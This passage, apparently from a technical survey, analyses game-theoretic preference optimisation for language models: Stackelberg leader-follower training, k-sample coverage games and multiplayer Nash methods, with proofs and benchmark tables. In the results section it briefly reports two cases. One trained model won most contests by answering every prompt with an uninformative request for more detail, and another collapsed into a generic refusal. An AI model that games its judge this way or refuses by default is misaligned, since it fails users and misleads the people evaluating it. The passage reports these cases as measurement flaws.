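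Without a penalty, the follower always gives the response that beats the leader's most often. In the cycle example, this leads to the following contests.

| Leader's response | Follower's best reply | Leader's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.2 |
| B | A | 0.3 |
| C | B | 0.4 |

The leader therefore gives C and the follower gives B. Randomising does not help the leader, because the follower sees the response before replying, so the leader's win rate is a weighted average of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and cannot exceed 0.4. The solution of the two-player game, with probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, guarantees a win rate of 0.5 against an opponent that cannot see the response, but only 0.32 against a follower that can.

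With finitely many responses, each has a worst-case win rate and at least one has the highest, so a solution without randomising always exists, even when preferences are cyclic. The leader can never guarantee a win rate above one half, because the follower can repeat the leader's response. The leader can guarantee one half only if some response never loses a majority contest.

Choosing responses by their worst case can favour one that loses to all the others. In an earlier example, A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.7, and all three beat D with probability 0.51. The worst-case win probability is 0.3 for A, B and C but 0.49 for D, so the leader always gives D, while the two-player solution never does. This is acceptable if users also read the follower's reply, but users who see only the leader's answer always get D.

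### When the leader and follower have one solution

Without penalties, the solution is not unique if two responses tie for the highest worst-case win rate or if the follower has two equally good replies. Both happen in the tie example, where the leader can give A or B, each with a worst-case win rate of one half, and the follower can answer either one with A or B. In the example with D, the leader has only one best response, but the follower can reply with A, B or C. The choice of reply changes what the user reads but not the leader's win rate.

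Responses can also have equal worst-case win rates when no two of them tie head to head. If the three annotators with rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B represent groups of equal size, each response has a worst-case win rate of 1/3, so every leader policy is optimal. If one group is larger than the others, the leader always gives that group's favourite, which is A when the shares are 34%, 33% and 33%. If 2% of the population then moves from the first group to the second, the leader switches entirely to B. In the two-player solution, the same move changes no probability by more than four percentage points. Pásztor and colleagues point out that the leader's choice, unlike a fitted reward, does not depend on which pairs the judges compared. However, it can still be very sensitive to the preferences themselves.

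The solution is unique if both players have a positive KL penalty and the leader's reference policy gives every response some probability. The proof applies the earlier result for a fixed opponent twice. For each leader response, the follower has a single best policy. With that policy fixed, each leader response has a fixed score, so the leader also has a single best policy. The condition on the leader's reference policy is needed because the objective does not determine the follower's reply to a response that the leader never gives.

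In the cycle example with uniform references and penalties of 0.1, the leader chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.11, 0.27 and 0.62. When the leader chooses C, the follower answers with B 72% of the time. The formula in the published proof gives leader probabilities of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.67, because it leaves out the follower's penalty, which the objective adds to the leader's score. Both versions have exactly one solution.

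Unlike in the two-player game, the penalty does not always keep equally good responses in their reference proportions. Suppose that in the tie example the follower's reference gives C 60% of the time after A but 20% after B. With penalties of 0.25, the leader's ratio of A to B is about 1:1.7, up from 1:3 in the reference, because A tends to draw weaker replies.

### What the leader and follower achieved in tests

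Pásztor and colleagues trained one language model in both roles. As the follower, it received the first answer and an instruction to improve that answer. The preferences came from five reward models, each trained to predict human ratings of one quality, such as helpfulness or verbosity. The probability that one response was preferred to another was the share of the five models that scored it at least as high as the other.

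With 20 answers per prompt, 57% of prompts had at least one majority cycle. This figure is not comparable to the rate of at most 3% that Xu and colleagues found for AI judges. Twenty answers contain 1,140 groups of three, and one cycle among them is enough for a prompt to count. The five "judges" also represented separate qualities, and two of these, complexity and verbosity, counted against an answer.

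The researchers compared their method with Nash-MD, the two-player method from the previous section, starting from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

| Parameters in starting model | Leader against Nash-MD | Follower against Nash-MD | Follower against leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

The follower consistently improves on the leader, but its advantage over Nash-MD disappears in the larger models, even though the follower uses two generated answers and Nash-MD uses only one. The largest leader was still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

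A test that gives each method the same number of samples is more favourable to the leader and follower. For the smallest model, the researchers drew up to five answers from each method, let one of the five reward models pick the best, and compared it with the best of the same number from the untrained model. As the number of samples rose from one to five, the average win rate of the leader and follower together rose from 73.8% to 76.5%, while Nash-MD's fell slightly, from 72.6% to 71.8%. The win rate of a model trained with a standard reward method fell from 59.4% to 33.8% because the model had collapsed into giving one generic refusal.

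These win rates depend on a flawed measure of quality. One version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model won 85% of contests against its starting model by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more detail.

In a larger test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a different AI judge. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. A DPO model with the same starting point reached 33.4%. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the leader rose from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the follower fell to 61.9%. A second answer can therefore win more comparisons while following the user's instructions less reliably.

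### Several responses and a user who chooses

A second answer is useful only if it differs from the first. Suppose 51% of people prefer X to Y and the rest prefer Y. With half credit for ties and no penalty, the leader gives X and the follower repeats it, so people who prefer Y never see it. The follower repeats X because a tie scores 0.5 and Y would score 0.49. The preference formula in the Stackelberg experiments discourages copying because it counts identical responses as a full win for the leader.

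Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that draws k responses to each prompt and lets the user pick a favourite. The opponent gives one response, and the model wins if the user likes any of its k responses at least as much as the opponent's, so an identical response counts as a win. They aim to guarantee a win rate that approaches 1 as k grows.

The two-player solution can waste the extra samples. In the example with X and Y, it always gives X, and any number of copies of X wins only 51% of contests against Y. A policy that gives X or Y with equal probability does much better with two samples, because it loses to Y only when the user prefers Y and both samples are X, which happens about 12% of the time.

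This comparison depends on the tie rule. Cai and Zheng state that always giving X is the only two-player solution. This is true if ties earn half credit. But under their rule for identical responses, drawing a single response from a policy that gives X 51% of the time would guarantee a win rate of 75%, while always giving X guarantees only 51%. The criticism therefore applies to the standard two-player game with half credit, but not to a game that uses their rule throughout.

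### The game with k + 1 players

Cai and Zheng define a game with k + 1 players to find a policy suited to k samples. Each player gives one response and wins if the user strictly prefers it to all k others. If there are finitely many possible responses, a standard theorem guarantees a symmetric equilibrium, in which every player uses the same policy.

At any symmetric equilibrium, k samples from the shared policy win at least k/(k + 1) of contests against any single response. The proof takes three steps:

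- For each user, at most one of the k + 1 responses can be strictly better than all the others. The players use the same policy, so each wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1).
- At an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another policy. Any other policy therefore also beats the remaining k responses with probability at most 1/(k + 1).
- Those k responses are k samples from the shared policy, so they win or tie at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

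The guarantee is 67% for two samples, 80% for four and 90% for nine. The proof applies to every symmetric equilibrium, so the equilibrium doesn't have to be unique. In the tie example, if indifferent users also count in favour of the k samples, every policy that never gives C is a symmetric equilibrium and has the guarantee.

However, the equilibrium must be symmetric. When three players choose between X and Y, it is also an equilibrium for two players to always give X and the third to always give Y. Two samples from a player who always gives X are both X, and they win only 51% of contests against Y. At the symmetric equilibrium, every player gives X 50.5% of the time, and two samples from this policy win at least 87.5% of contests.

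No method can guarantee a rate above k/(k + 1) in general. If every ranking of m responses is equally common, even a model that chooses its k responses jointly cannot guarantee more than k/(k + 1) · (1 + 1/m), which approaches k/(k + 1) as m grows. The guarantee is weaker against an opponent that gives several responses. Nine samples win at least 70% of contests against three, and Cai and Zheng show that no method can guarantee more than 75%.

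The tie rule matters here too, because if everyone has the same favourite response, an opponent that always gives it can at best be tied. With half credit for ties, no number of samples could then guarantee a win rate above one half. The result is best understood as a measure of coverage, in that users rarely prefer a single outside response to everything they were offered.

Optimizing for coverage can make individual answers worse. Suppose 90% of people prefer X to Y. With two samples, the symmetric equilibrium gives X 75% of the time, which raises the guaranteed win rate from 90% to 94% compared with two copies of X. But a user who reads only one response gets Y a quarter of the time. Counting ties as half a win, a single response sampled this way has a win rate of only 40% against a model that always gives X. Optimizing for coverage therefore suits a product that shows several answers,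 or one that can predict which answer each user will prefer.

Training such a policy also requires more information than pairwise preferences provide. Suppose that in one population, half of users rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in another population all six rankings are equally common. Every pair is evenly split in both populations. But when users choose among all three responses, they never choose B in the first population and choose it a third of the time in the second. To distinguish the two populations, a developer would need choices from larger sets or several comparisons from the same person.

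The work is theoretical and includes no experiments. Cai and Zheng know of no general guarantee that self-play reaches an equilibrium when k is above 1, but they show that a developer can approach the k/(k + 1) rate by storing past policies, picking one at random for each prompt and drawing all k responses from it. For a large language model, this method has the storage problem described in the previous section.

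### More opponents for one model

Wu and colleagues also use more than two players in Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO), but each model still gives one response and users do not choose among samples. The objective for player i is

score of player i = the probability that a judge prefers i's response to the other players' responses − τ · KL(player i's policy, reference)

In their text and training rule, the first term is player i's win rate averaged over the other players, but in their formula a judge compares one response with the whole group at once.

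With average win rates, extra players do not change the solution. If all the others use the same policy, the average win rate against them equals the win rate against that policy, so, as Cai and Zheng observe, the two-player solution is still an equilibrium when every player uses it. With half credit and a KL penalty, it is also the only equilibrium, because the win rates of every pair of players still add to one. Without a penalty, the players in the example with X and Y would still always give X, however many there were, so drawing more samples would not help.

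Group comparisons can define a different game, to which the uniqueness proof for two-player games does not apply. Wu and colleagues motivate group comparisons with the Luce model, which cannot represent cyclic preferences because it gives each response a single reward.

Their uniqueness proof shows that in a single training step, exactly one policy minimises the loss given the opponents' current policies. It does not show that the whole game has only one equilibrium. They also claim, based on earlier work in game theory, that when all players share the same judge, the average policy over T updates approaches an equilibrium with an error of order 1/√T. This claim is sound for average win rates, but in games with group comparisons the average policy need not approach a Nash equilibrium.

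In a second version, each player learns from a different reward model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that training is then not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. If there are finitely many responses, an equilibrium still exists because each player's score is a concave function of its own policy. However, there may be several equilibria, and the players' policies may differ from one another.

### Whether extra opponents helped

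In the main version of MNPO, the opponents are earlier versions of the model being trained. Wu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model, for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge for evaluation. INPO, in the table below, is the method from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, in which the opponent is the latest model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
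|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| MNPO, past versions as opponents | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |
| MNPO, three reward models | 56.01 to 59.64 | 50.34 to 51.17 | 7.07 to 7.52 |

MNPO with past versions leads INPO on all three tests, most clearly on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval, MNPO scored 54.34 with two players, 57.27 with three and 57.42 with four, so nearly all of the gain came from the third player. But Wu and colleagues also classify INPO as a three-player method, because it uses both the latest model and the reference, so the number of players alone cannot explain its lower score. They also tuned MNPO's weights on past versions but ran INPO with its published settings.

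The experiments do not test whether MNPO handles cycles better. In the main version, a single reward model supplied all the training labels, so the preferences contained no cycles. In the version with several reward models, going from two players to three raised AlpacaEval scores by 1.8 to 3.9 points, but it also added a third reward model, which provided new information about quality. The gains could come from that information, or from steadier training against a mixture of past models, without any change in which policy is best.
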